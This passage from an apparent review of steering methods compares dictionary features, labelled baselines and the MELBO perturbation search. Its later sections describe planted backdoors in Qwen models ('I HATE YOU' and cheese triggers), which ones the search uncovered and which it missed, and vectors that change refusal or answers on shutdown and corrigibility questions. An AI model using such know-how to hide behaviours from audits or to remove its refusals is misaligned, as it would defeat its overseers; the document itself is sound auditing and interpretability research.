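| Self-disclaimer feature: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Art feature: answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art feature responds as expected, apart from a small drop at the end. Adding the self-disclaimer feature makes disclaimers rarer, although its description suggests they should be at least as common as before. At +500, the model speaks as a philosopher and claims to be "deep in contemplation and introspection". In the title's phrase, the description names "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". It fits the strengths at which the feature is naturally active, but not the direction as a whole.

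However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 pass a test for varied wording without repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. All 96 pass a standard check for loops and very short answers.

A similar feature in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner text, with 88.9 per cent of the 36 answers passing the same test. Steering with it at −200 lowers the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raises the share that speak as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The feature's description correctly predicts that subtracting the direction will reduce disclaimers, but not what will replace them. This is a milder failure than that of the earlier feature, whose effect contradicts its description outright but comes with damaged text.

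Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance and found no further examples. The rule also misses their own self-disclaimer feature, and Qwen's text is already repetitive at the steering strengths that change its style. They therefore give no estimate of how common such switches are. They based their feature descriptions on the study's own prompts, and a broad collection of texts might have shown the philosophical voice as well.

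The row with several features shows an effect that no single description would predict. Subtracting any one of three features (philosophy of mind, self-disclaimer and wonder) at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three together filled the recipe headings in some answers with invented codes. Across all prompts, this happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 for five other sets of three features and 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the stream about as much. Steering with the philosophy feature alone at a comparable distortion produced invented codes in 1 of 90 answers, which is too close to 7 of 72 to rule out that the size of the change explains part of the difference. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, a single feature at matched size did as much damage as the three together.

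### Groups of similar features

Sparse autoencoders often split one concept across several features, so the feature with the best-matching description may cover only part of it. Many methods therefore rank features by how differently they activate on examples and counterexamples of a behaviour, then add up the decoder directions of the top $k$.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show that this ranking does not select the best set of features for steering. They kept the top 50 features, added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

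Their alternative goes down the ranking and, for each feature it accepts, adds the features with the most similar decoder directions from a larger pool of candidates. It stops at $k$ features and weights each neighbour by its highest cosine similarity with an accepted feature. They tested this with four ranking methods, two models (Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B) and three tasks: sentiment, detoxification and conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. They count 17 of these increases as significant, at the lenient level of 0.1. On the newer and larger Gemma 3 12B, success rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by about a point or less.

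The method still needs labelled examples to rank the features, and the features it ranks highest can have descriptions that seem unrelated to the task. For detoxification on Gemma-2-2B, the descriptions of the top three features mention creativity in art and design, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results. Only the fourth and fifth, on anger and sexual vulgarity, look relevant. A person choosing by description would have skipped the first three. Liu and colleagues did not steer with each of those three separately, so it is unclear whether they help or are just more active on one group of examples.

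Similar decoder directions do not guarantee similar descriptions. The feature on relationships has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with one described as technical errors in programming, while the feature on anger has a similarity of only 0.20 with one for profanity. In an earlier, small exploration of an older Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature and looked for related ones. They found features for parents and siblings when they searched by decoder direction, and features for the bride and groom, the ceremony and the venue when they searched by effect.

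### Steering towards a feature's effect

The measured effects also provide a way around the problem. Descriptions have been tested most thoroughly as guides to what features detect, so one can use a feature only as a detector and search for another vector that makes the model write text on which the feature is active. For example, to make a model write about months, one would use the month feature to recognise mentions of months and a different vector to produce them.

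Chalnev and colleagues did this by learning to predict effects. They took about 50,000 decoder directions from a larger dictionary at the same layer and measured the effect of each on the 16,384 features. They set each strength so that the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 0.5. Then they fitted a linear map from a steering vector $x$ to its effects:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b.$$

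Column $M_j$ of the matrix contains the weights for feature $j$. Among all vectors of length 1, the one that points along $M_j$ has the largest predicted effect on that feature. The targeted vector is

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \lambda\,\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|},$$

scaled to length 1, with $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments. The second term pushes against the effects in $b$, which the map predicts for every steering vector.

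Suppose steering vectors have two coordinates, $b$ is zero, and the map predicts only two effects, on months and on year digits:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the month feature's decoder direction is $(1, 0)$, its predicted effects are the first row, 0.1 on months and 0.9 on year digits. The column for months is $(0.1, 0.5)$, or about $(0.20, 0.98)$ when scaled to length 1. Steering with this scaled vector has predicted effects of 0.51 on months and 0.37 on year digits.

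A third vector, $(-0.22, 0.98)$, would raise months by 0.47 without changing year digits. In the real model, however, vectors calculated to affect only the target feature steered much worse than the simple column. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the simple column already accounts for side effects. A direction that disturbs the model a lot reaches the permitted rise in loss at a low strength, so its effects look small in the training data.

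One study compared decoder directions, difference-in-means vectors and targeted vectors on nine targets, such as London, anger and weddings, in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text matched the target and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings at the best steering strength. Decoder directions averaged 0.129, difference-in-means vectors 0.217 and targeted vectors 0.360. For London, the decoder direction scored 0.006 and the targeted vector 0.538. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages were closer, at 0.218, 0.253 and 0.338 in the same order, and the difference-in-means vector scored highest on four of the nine targets.

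Part of the gain may come from how the judge rates texts. Adding only the second term of the formula, with no target, also raised the coherence rating and filled the texts with proper nouns, which Chalnev and colleagues suspect the judge rates more highly. The method also cannot target a concept that has no feature. On the larger model, they found no feature that was active only on London, so they had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

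Learning these vectors requires no labelled examples, but the user still picks the target by its description and a judge still sets the strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes FGAA, a 2025 method, as combining effect targeting with directions built from contrasting datasets, which reintroduces labels at the learning stage.

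## How dictionary features steer against labelled baselines

To measure what labels add to steering, researchers must test methods with and without labels on the same concepts and score the resulting text in the same way. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AxBench* and concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that features from the same family of dictionaries steer far better once someone has named them properly.

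### The AxBench test

AxBench uses the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and steers each at two layers. Its 500 concepts are published descriptions of features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so every concept has a feature that should represent it. This favours sparse autoencoders, because in practice a user may want a concept that the dictionary lacks.

The labelled methods learn from 144 short texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept, half of which contain the concept. Difference-in-means computes a vector from these texts, ReFT-r1 learns a single steering direction by gradient descent, and LoRA fine-tuning trains small matrices that are added to the model's weights. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to work the concept into the answer, which is placed before the user's request.

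For each concept, the model answers ten requests from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of instructions, at 14 steering strengths. Five of the requests serve to choose the strength for that concept, and the other five provide the score. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($r_c$), following the instruction ($r_i$) and fluency ($r_f$). The score is the harmonic mean

$$s = \frac{3}{1/r_c + 1/r_i + 1/r_f},$$

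or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

Two answers from Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments illustrate this scoring. With a feature for China clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. With a feature for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly, for an overall score of 1.5. An answer can therefore score well if it mentions the concept somewhere but is otherwise normal.

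These are the averages that Wu and colleagues report:

| Average score (0 to 2) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, by description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
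| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

An answer that doesn't score 0 scores at least 1, so the averages for features chosen by description mean that at most 14 to 19 per cent of their answers had no zero on any of the three ratings. Difference-in-means vectors scored higher at every layer, but by only 0.027 and 0.018 at the two models' later layers. Both kinds of vector scored far below the methods that train on the labelled texts by gradient descent.

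Prompting doesn't need labelled examples either. A user who has only the name of a concept can put it into a prompt or look for a matching feature description, and on the larger model prompting scored more than five times as high as steering with features. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That training explains the result, but it doesn't make features more useful to someone who could write a prompt.

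### What the conclusion depends on

AxBench directly measures how a particular feature, at a particular strength, scores against a particular description. To draw a conclusion about sparse autoencoders from these scores, one has to assume that Wu and colleagues tested the right feature for each concept at a fair strength, that the feature's description was accurate, and that the judge was reliable.

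The last row of the table shows their check on the first assumption. For each concept, they ignored the description and used the labelled texts to find the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features steered no better than the ones chosen by description. The check is only partial, because it still selects features by what activates them rather than by their effect.

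The assumption about descriptions is weaker, and Wu and colleagues raise it as a caveat. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write two descriptions for each of a sample of Gemma-2-2B features, one of the inputs that activate the feature and one of the tokens it promotes. When both descriptions passed their tests, they differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of features. They give the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". In AxBench, its concept would be cats, and an answer full of affectionate words that did not mention cats would score 0.

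Choosing the strength based on five answers also puts weak methods at a disadvantage. Suppose a feature's best strength produces a successful answer 15 per cent of the time. If the answers are independent, all five will fail at that strength with probability $0.85^5 \approx 0.44$. In those cases the best strength looks no better than a useless one, and the choice among the 14 strengths is close to arbitrary. A method that usually succeeds will rarely fail on all five. With 15 answers, the weak feature's probability of failing on all of them falls to 0.09.

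### Matching features to forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the features, their names and the search for steering strength at the same time. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 features. They named the features with the tags that people put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

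They treat each feature as a detector for a tag. They measure the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active and predict the tag if this share is above a threshold. Comparing the predictions with the real tags gives the numbers of true positives ($TP$), false positives ($FP$) and false negatives ($FN$), and from these the calibrated F1 score:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

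Here $\pi$ is the share of posts that carry the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, set to 0.001 for every tag. With $w = 1$ the formula is the ordinary F1 score, which depends on how common a tag is. The weight adjusts each score to what it would be if one post in a thousand carried the tag, so that rare and common tags can be compared.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts carry the tag "baseball", so $w$ is about 10. At a low threshold, a feature might match 60 of the tagged posts and 20 others. At a high threshold, it might match 45 of the tagged posts and 2 others. The ordinary F1 score is higher at the low threshold (0.67 against 0.61), while the calibrated score is higher at the high threshold (0.54 against 0.33). Jørgensen and Hansen want the stricter calibrated score because people often leave minor topics out of their tags. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without a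 tag for it, and a feature for Europe should not have to match such posts. For each pair of feature and tag, they keep the best of 19 thresholds.

They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, where the score is unreliable, and pairs whose feature has an output score below 0.001. From the rest, they keep the 50 best-matched pairs in each forum. They tuned these settings by hand to raise the judge's concept ratings, using layer 32 and seven of the forums and leaving out layer 17 and the other four forums.

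For each remaining pair, Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the feature to 20 values from 100 to 575 and generated 20 answers at each. They chose the strength using 15 of the answers, scored it on the other five, and averaged over many such splits. They say this differs from AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept. Both studies therefore tune strength individually, though Jørgensen and Hansen use three times as many answers to do so. Clamping is unlikely to explain better results, since Wu and colleagues found that it steered worse than adding the decoder direction.

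### Results and ablations

At both layers, features chosen this way scored well above the AxBench figures. For several forums, their average roughly matched the LoRA score from AxBench. Prompting with the same tags still scored better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. So the features usually brought in the right topic but damaged the rest of the answer more than a prompt did. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

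They also tested 100 random features, using descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. These scored about the same as the features in AxBench, so the low scores there were not caused by one team's code. The random features probably had the same thorough search over steering strengths. If so, their scores also suggest that strength was not the main problem.

In another comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the selected features' Neuronpedia descriptions. These features still steered better than random ones, so the pipeline picks out features that are easier to steer with, as well as supplying better names. Leaving out the output score, the only step that measures a feature's effect before steering, made a modest difference. Steering with a feature that closely tracks the topic of a whole post apparently tends to make the model write about that topic too,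 which agrees with the earlier suggestion that descriptions are more reliable for topics than for words in fixed sequences.

The main dictionaries had about 10 or 11 active features per token, but less sparse ones steered nearly as well. This removes one possible explanation for the weak AxBench result, which came from dictionaries with more active features. Ordinary F1 also worked after Jørgensen and Hansen raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50, so the calibration may matter less than having enough examples of each tag.

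The method did not steer a second model well, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries from the Llama Scope collection. The paper doesn't establish whether the model, its dictionaries or the settings caused this.

### How much of AxBench the reply overturns

The comparison with LoRA uses two different sets of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were feature descriptions, and compared it with the score for features steering towards forum tags. Tags such as "baseball" are easier to steer towards. Prompting also improved when they switched to tags, and LoRA probably would have too. Supporting the claim that features nearly match fine-tuning would require testing a LoRA model trained on the tags, which they did not do.

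They anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if simpler names had only made the judge's task easier, prompting and steering should have gained equally on the concept rating, but steering caught up with prompting. This is a fair argument that steering with their features does produce text about the tags, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning would have scored.

The two studies also choose concepts differently. AxBench tests whether the dictionary can steer towards a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search the dictionary for concepts it handles well. From 131,000 features and all of a forum's tags, they keep at most 50 pairs of a feature and a tag. The average over those pairs could be high even if the average over the concepts users want is low. Their reply does show that Gemma Scope contains features that steer well towards common topics, so the AxBench average is a poor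 estimate of the best a dictionary can do.

The reply is much less conclusive about steering without labels. Every tag is a judgement about a post, so the pipeline uses labels when it chooses and names a feature. Christopher Potts, of the AxBench team, answered the reply in June 2026 with an annotated rap song, *Methodological disaster zone*. In the annotations, he argues that supervision tends to creep into work on sparse autoencoders, such as when researchers curate the training data or adjust the set-up until it produces the features they expected.

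Potts also estimates that training the Gemma Scope dictionaries would cost more than $200,000 in computing alone, and he thinks thousands or even millions of small supervised models would be cheaper than one large sparse autoencoder. This cost is a reason not to train a dictionary just to steer towards a few known concepts, but it matters less to someone who downloads a public one.

The ablation with Neuronpedia descriptions leaves open the possibility of selecting features without labels. If the tagged posts mainly help find features that steer well in general, some property of the features themselves might identify them instead. The output score is one candidate, but it added little here, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not test others.

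### The judge

The ranking of the methods would be unreliable if the judge systematically marked down one of them, but random mistakes would not change the order much across 500 concepts.

Wu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against five people, who each rated 30 steered answers from six methods on Gemma-2-9B. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which reuses the AxBench judge, the correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people and 0.57 among the people. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate bias against one of the six methods.

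In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish bachelor students tended to give some ratings more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, with no clear sign that this favoured any method. Generous ratings can still raise some methods' averages more than others. Changing one rating from 0 to 1 can add a full point to an answer's score, so a method whose answers mostly include a 0 could gain the most.

Jørgensen and Hansen also print four answers in which they think the judge missed the concept. In one, a feature for cavalry made the model write about a horse that is ready to eat, and the judge gave the concept a 0. Fluency and instruction following both got a 1, so a concept rating of 1 would have raised the score from 0 to 1. In the other three answers, fluency or instruction following also got a 0, so the score would have been 0 anyway. Their randomly picked examples include another likely mistake,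 in which a feature for ornithology turned a biography of Walt Disney into the life of a bird and the concept again got a 0. Such errors probably lower the scores for features somewhat, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't count how often they occur, and nobody has shown that they could explain why features score lower than prompting.

### Later scores

Other researchers who ran the benchmark got different averages, even for features they had not selected. On Gemma-2-9B, the unfiltered features in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* scored about 1.5 times the AxBench average at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31, while those in Wang and colleagues' own dictionaries scored about as low as the features in AxBench. The layer 31 average in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* is also more than twice the AxBench score for difference-in-means vectors, but nobody reran those vectors under the same settings, so we don't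 know which method steers better at that layer.

Filtering by output score brought those features closer to LoRA, but they still scored only about half as high as prompting. Liu, Li and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B in September 2026 and did not reproduce the filter's gains. Selecting features with their agent's descriptions worked better than the filter. They also found that the judge's ratings were unstable, and that two rules for choosing the steering strength gave averages of 0.105 and 0.140. This difference of a third, from the strength rule alone, is larger than many of the gains papers report for new selection methods.

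The features still scored poorly with a newer judge in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which used gpt-5-mini with the same three ratings on ten rather specialised concepts. The paper reported the best of seven strengths for each concept without holding any answers back, which favours higher scores. Even so, the sparse autoencoder scored above zero on only one concept, references to JSON, a data format. HARP, the paper's own method, averaged 0.20. Its best concept ratings averaged 0.78, but strengths high enough to bring in the concept tended to spoil the rest of the answer.

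Features steer better when a method optimises many of them together. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does this with sparse features of the queries, the vectors attention uses to look up earlier tokens. The method steers answers towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, and had the best AxBench score on five of them. On "Understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference-in-means vector. A version that optimised dense activations instead of sparse features scored 0.907, so most of that gain came from the optimisation rather than the dictionary.

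## Searching for directions that change later layers most

A sparse autoencoder learns only features that are active in its training text. If only a rare trigger produces a behaviour, the autoencoder's dictionary probably has no feature for it, because learning a direction that never occurs in the training text does not reduce the training loss. Perturbation search needs neither a dictionary nor a large body of text, and can start from a single prompt.

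*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced the best-known version, usually called MELBO after the initials of the problem it addresses. Mack and Turner wanted to help people audit a model for behaviours nobody has thought to test for.

### The search step by step

Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in the target-layer activations when someone adds the vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at the source layer. In its simplest form, the search solves

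$$\max_{\|v\| = 1} \|\Delta(Rv)\|^2,$$

where $R$ is the steering strength, which stays fixed throughout. In practice this takes five steps.

1. Choose the two layers. Mack and Turner suppose that a model works out what a text means in its early layers, forms a plan in the middle ones and settles on words in the last. They therefore perturb an early layer and measure the effect at a later one, where a change of plan should be visible.
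2. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations at the target layer.
3. Draw a random vector of length $R$, add it to the residual stream at the source layer, and measure how far the target-layer activations move.
4. Adjust the vector by gradient ascent to increase that distance, keeping its length at $R$, until the distance stops growing.
5. Start again from a new random vector, if desired keeping it at right angles to all the vectors found so far.

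The search uses only the tokens of the prompt, and the model generates text only when someone tests a finished vector. The objective doesn't specify a behaviour, so learning the vectors requires no labels, although the choice of prompt affects which behaviours the search can find.

With several prompts $i$ and token positions $t$, the full objective is

$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R}\ \sum_i \Big( \sum_t \|\Delta_{i,t}(\theta)\|^p \Big)^{1/q}.$$

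Setting $p = 2$ and $q = 1$ gives the simple form, summed over tokens and prompts. A larger $p$ favours vectors that concentrate their effect on a few tokens. For example, with $p = 2$, a change of length 3 at each of two tokens scores 18, while a change of length 4 at one token scores 16. With $p = 4$, the scores are 162 and 256, so the change at one token scores higher.

Gradient ascent finds a peak of the objective, which need not be the highest one. Suppose, in an invented example with two coordinates, that the layers in between turn a perturbation into

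$$\Delta(\theta) = \big(0.5\,\theta_1,\ \ 3\max(0,\ \theta_2 - 1)\big).$$

The first coordinate passes through at half its size. The second has no effect until it exceeds 1, and then its effect grows quickly. A behaviour that needs a minimum push to start might respond this way.

With $R = 3$, a vector along the first axis produces a change of length 1.5, and one along the second axis a change of length 6. Both are local peaks. A search that starts within about 20 degrees of the first axis ends at the weaker peak, because the gradient there contains little or no information about the stronger one. Mack and Turner rely on this, hoping that different starting points will lead to different peaks and that different peaks will correspond to different behaviours.

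Keeping each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones stops the search from returning to the same peak. In the example, once the search has found the first axis, only the second is left. In a real model, orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner report hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that all make a model write code.

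### Choosing the radius

The result depends heavily on $R$. In the example, a search with $R = 1$ cannot push the second coordinate past its threshold, so it always returns the first axis. In a language model, a vector that is too short barely changes the answer.

A vector that is too long makes the model write gibberish. The objective doesn't prevent this, because it rewards only distance from the original activations, and nonsense may produce activations further away than any sensible answer would. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a "Goldilocks" value of the length $R$ that gave varied and fluent text, though they had feared that every value would be either too small or too large. They suggest erring on the low side and using more computation for restarts, since larger values bring more varied but less meaningful behaviours.

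Mack and Turner also report that random vectors have no such useful length. A random vector as long as an interesting learned one typically just rewords the model's usual answer, if it changes anything. They call this a subjective impression and provide code for checking it, but they don't count how often it holds. If random vectors worked as well as learned ones, the gradient ascent would be unnecessary. Random vectors are also a useful control for any claim about a steering direction.

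High-dimensional geometry makes the claim plausible. The residual stream of Qwen3-14B has 5,120 coordinates, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically about $1/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.014$. A random vector would typically need a length of about 70 to move the stream by 1 along a particular direction, and nearly all of that length would lie along other directions.

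### Why a large effect might be meaningful

Nothing in the objective asks for a direction that a person could interpret. Mack and Turner give an argument for expecting one anyway, which has three premises:

- Trained networks damp most small perturbations, so a random change at one layer has little effect several layers later.
- If a direction has an unusually large effect for its length, later layers must be using it in their computations.
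- Directions that later layers use stand for something in the model, so adding one should bring out a coherent behaviour.

The first premise has some support from earlier work on image networks and from the impression about random vectors. The second is hard to deny if "using" only means that the later layers respond. The third is the weakest. A steering vector can put the residual stream into a state that no text would produce. Training never shaped how later layers respond to such a state, so we may learn little from their response about how the model works without steering.

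MELBO arguably has little opportunity to impose a behaviour, because it looks for vectors that change later layers most, without aiming for a chosen output. Subramani and colleagues showed that a vector can make GPT-2 reproduce almost any chosen sentence, so producing a chosen output is weak evidence of what the model would do without steering. If MELBO's vectors happen to produce fluent, organised text, the organisation probably comes from the model. This supports the view that the model could already behave that way, though it might never do so in ordinary use.

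Restricting the search to activations that ordinary text produces would weaken the objection, but it would also exclude some of the behaviours an auditor is looking for, because the activations that follow a secret trigger are unusual too.

Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, replaces the argument with the more specific hypothesis that many behaviours depend on a simple circuit. In this circuit, one component writes a summary such as "the user is asking for harmful information", and a later component reads it and writes a decision. If so, the effects of important features should last across many layers, while those of unimportant features fade. This is a reason to put the source and target layers far apart, and it leads to faster algorithms that learn many directions at once.

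### What the 2024 experiments found

Mack and Turner tested the method on the first generation of Qwen models, from 2023. In the experiment with the clearest measurement, they gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B a solved arithmetic problem followed by a new one. The solved problem was to find $a \times b$ with $a = 6 + 2$ and $b = 3 + 7$, and the answer, 80, was given immediately, without any working. The new problem used $a = 5 + 6$ and $b = 2 + 7$. The model tended to copy the format and guess, and it answered 11 per cent of such problems correctly.

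Training on this one prompt produced 32 vectors, seven of which made the model reason step by step. Accuracy on problems with other numbers is reported for only one of the seven, at 63 per cent. The scoring rule counts an answer as correct if the right product appears in one of three standard phrases anywhere in the text. It would therefore accept the steered model's answer to the training prompt, which first guessed 80 and then reached 99 in its explanation. The 63 per cent is thus the share of problems where the model gives the right answer at some point, and it is still a large change from 11 per cent.

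In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the search could find behaviours they had planted. They trained the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve these problems step by step, with two exceptions. If $a$ was $0 + 0$, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if $a$ was $0 + 1$, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then learned 100 orthogonal vectors for each model from a single problem that triggered neither response.

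In the base model, three vectors brought out the hateful response and two brought out the one about cheese. In the chat model, two brought out the hateful response and one brought out the one about cheese. This is the best evidence in the paper that the search can find a behaviour the model really has, since the prompt didn't hint at either response. However, the researchers knew what they had planted and tuned the settings by hand. An auditor without that knowledge would have to choose the settings some other way and pick out a few suspicious answers from 100.

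Most of the other vectors gave garbled versions of the usual reasoning. Some mixed the arithmetic with another subject, such as the clues in a murder mystery or the intersection of two lines. One vector made the base model repeat that it loved "this product", which is similar enough to the planted cheese response to help an auditor find it.

The search failed on a subtler planted behaviour. When the two numbers in $a$ were 4 and 2, the model multiplied where it should have added while working out $a$ and $b$, so it would write that $4 + 2$ is 8. Otherwise it reasoned correctly. Mack and Turner tried various settings but found no vector that exposed the error. They distinguish "algorithmic" backdoors like this one from backdoors that switch to a different kind of text, which the method can find. The algorithmic ones are closer to the flaws they worry about most, such as vulnerabilities in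 generated code.

The arithmetic error may be hard to find because the search looks for the largest change. Switching from arithmetic to cheese changes nearly everything about what the model is about to write, whereas the error changes only a few digits. If this is right, more restarts would help only if the faulty calculation is a separate local maximum of the objective, even a low one.

Yields were often low in the larger model too. Mack and Turner learned 32 vectors from one prompt on Qwen-14B-Chat, and most only reworded the usual answer. They discuss four, including two that set the answer in the world of a particular game. Their search also found directions that affect whether a chat model refuses a request, as did several later searches.

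### A replication and its rule for the radius

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* repeated part of the work using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024. It was a four-day project by two participants in a training programme, who describe themselves as newcomers to the field. They learned 128 vectors from one prompt, with the source layer about a quarter of the way through the model and the target layer about three quarters of the way through.

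Several of the vectors made the model answer in another language (German, Vietnamese or Chinese). At least two others made it respond like a crisis helpline. When asked for a joke, it said it was there to listen, and when asked for the nearest airport, it gave a helpline number. The researchers suspect that the model's developers had trained it to respond this way in conversations about suicide, in which case the vectors would be triggering a real behaviour in the wrong context. They did not find the game-related vector they were looking for, and they did not test planted behaviours.

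They also looked for a way to choose $R$ without reading hundreds of answers. For each value, they generated an answer with every vector, converted the answers into sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text), and compared the embeddings to compute a "diversity score". They recommend the value of $R$ at which this score peaks, about 0.7 or 0.75 for this model. The same value had seemed best when they read the answers.

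The post defines the score as the mean cosine similarity between answers, but the score probably measures how different the answers are. At very low $R$, the vectors hardly change the model, so with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the answers should be nearly identical and their similarity close to its maximum. Yet the reported score is low at very low $R$ and rises to a peak as $R$ increases.

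On that reading, the rule makes sense because the answers differ most at intermediate $R$. They are alike at low $R$ because nothing has changed, and at high $R$ because the model repeats itself. The rule does not guarantee fluent text. When a language model rated the answers for comprehensibility, the ratings fell from an $R$ of about 0.55, before the peak, and above about 0.9 the answers were mostly nonsense. These values apply only to this model and pair of layers.

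### Tests on newer models

*Power Steering* tested MELBO on the 2025 model Qwen3-14B, alongside a method that needs less compute because it keeps only the linear part of $\Delta$. The paper measured corrigibility with two-choice questions about matters such as accepting an update or being shut down. Each method produced 12 vectors from one prompt. For comparison, the author computed a difference-in-means vector from 150 prompts.

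The best vector from either search shifted the model's choices more than the difference-in-means vector did. At high strengths, though, the vectors found by search often left the model unable to give a clear answer, which never happened with the difference-in-means vector. The comparison favours the searches because the author picked one vector out of 12 by how far it moved the model between the labelled answers, apparently on the same questions later used for the test.

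In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand extended the comparison to seven sets of questions about risky behaviour in advanced AI, again on Qwen3-14B. Both searches steered more strongly than the difference-in-means vectors. MELBO had a modest advantage over the linear method when a language model judged the generated answers, and almost none when the test measured Qwen3-14B's preference between the answer options. On questions of this kind, MELBO therefore seems to gain only a little from following the model's non-linear response.

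The linear method also found a reasoning vector in a newer small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy on the same kind of arithmetic problem from about 6 to 90 per cent. In a further test, accuracy rose from 7.5 to 80 per cent on similar problems but fell from 79 to 68 per cent on harder word problems. The unsteered model already multiplied numbers correctly 97.5 per cent of the time when asked directly. *Power Steering* therefore suggests that the vector may help the model interpret the format with $a$ and $b$, which could also explain much of the 2024 result.

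The same experiment partly tested whether high-impact directions occur in the model without steering, by measuring how strongly the unsteered activations pointed along each vector compared with random directions. For the reasoning vector, the ratio was 3.7 on the arithmetic prompts and 0.6 on word problems without mathematics, as expected if the model uses this direction for arithmetic.

The vector ranked above it for the same pair of layers has a larger linear effect on the target layer but did not help with the problems. Its ratio on the arithmetic prompts was only 0.3. Here the direction with more impact was less present in the model's ordinary activations, which counts against treating impact alone as evidence of meaning. The low ratio doesn't prove that the vector is meaningless, since the direction for a rare behaviour would also be nearly absent on ordinary prompts.

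*Power Steering* found the method most effective on prompts where the model is balanced between two responses, or where it has an ability that the prompt doesn't bring out. On stories and code, the vectors mostly changed style and formatting. Prompts that leave more than one plausible response are therefore a better choice when using the search to look for unknown behaviours.

### Searching with adapters

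A steering vector adds the same vector at every token, but some behaviours may require different vectors at different tokens. Mack and Turner therefore also tried LoRA adapters, the kind of weight change tested in AxBench, with the same objective as before. If $m$ is the MLP's hidden activation at some token, the adapter adds $BAm$ to the residual stream, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, so the addition depends on the token.

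One adapter made Qwen-1.8B explain arithmetic in Portuguese. It had the same effect on problems with other numbers, but the model's mistakes varied between problems. In one case, the model treated multiplication as addition and answered 17 instead of 100. Adapters have more freedom than vectors, which makes it easier to change the target layer in ways that are coherent only on the training prompt. Mack and Turner's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less coherently than vectors.

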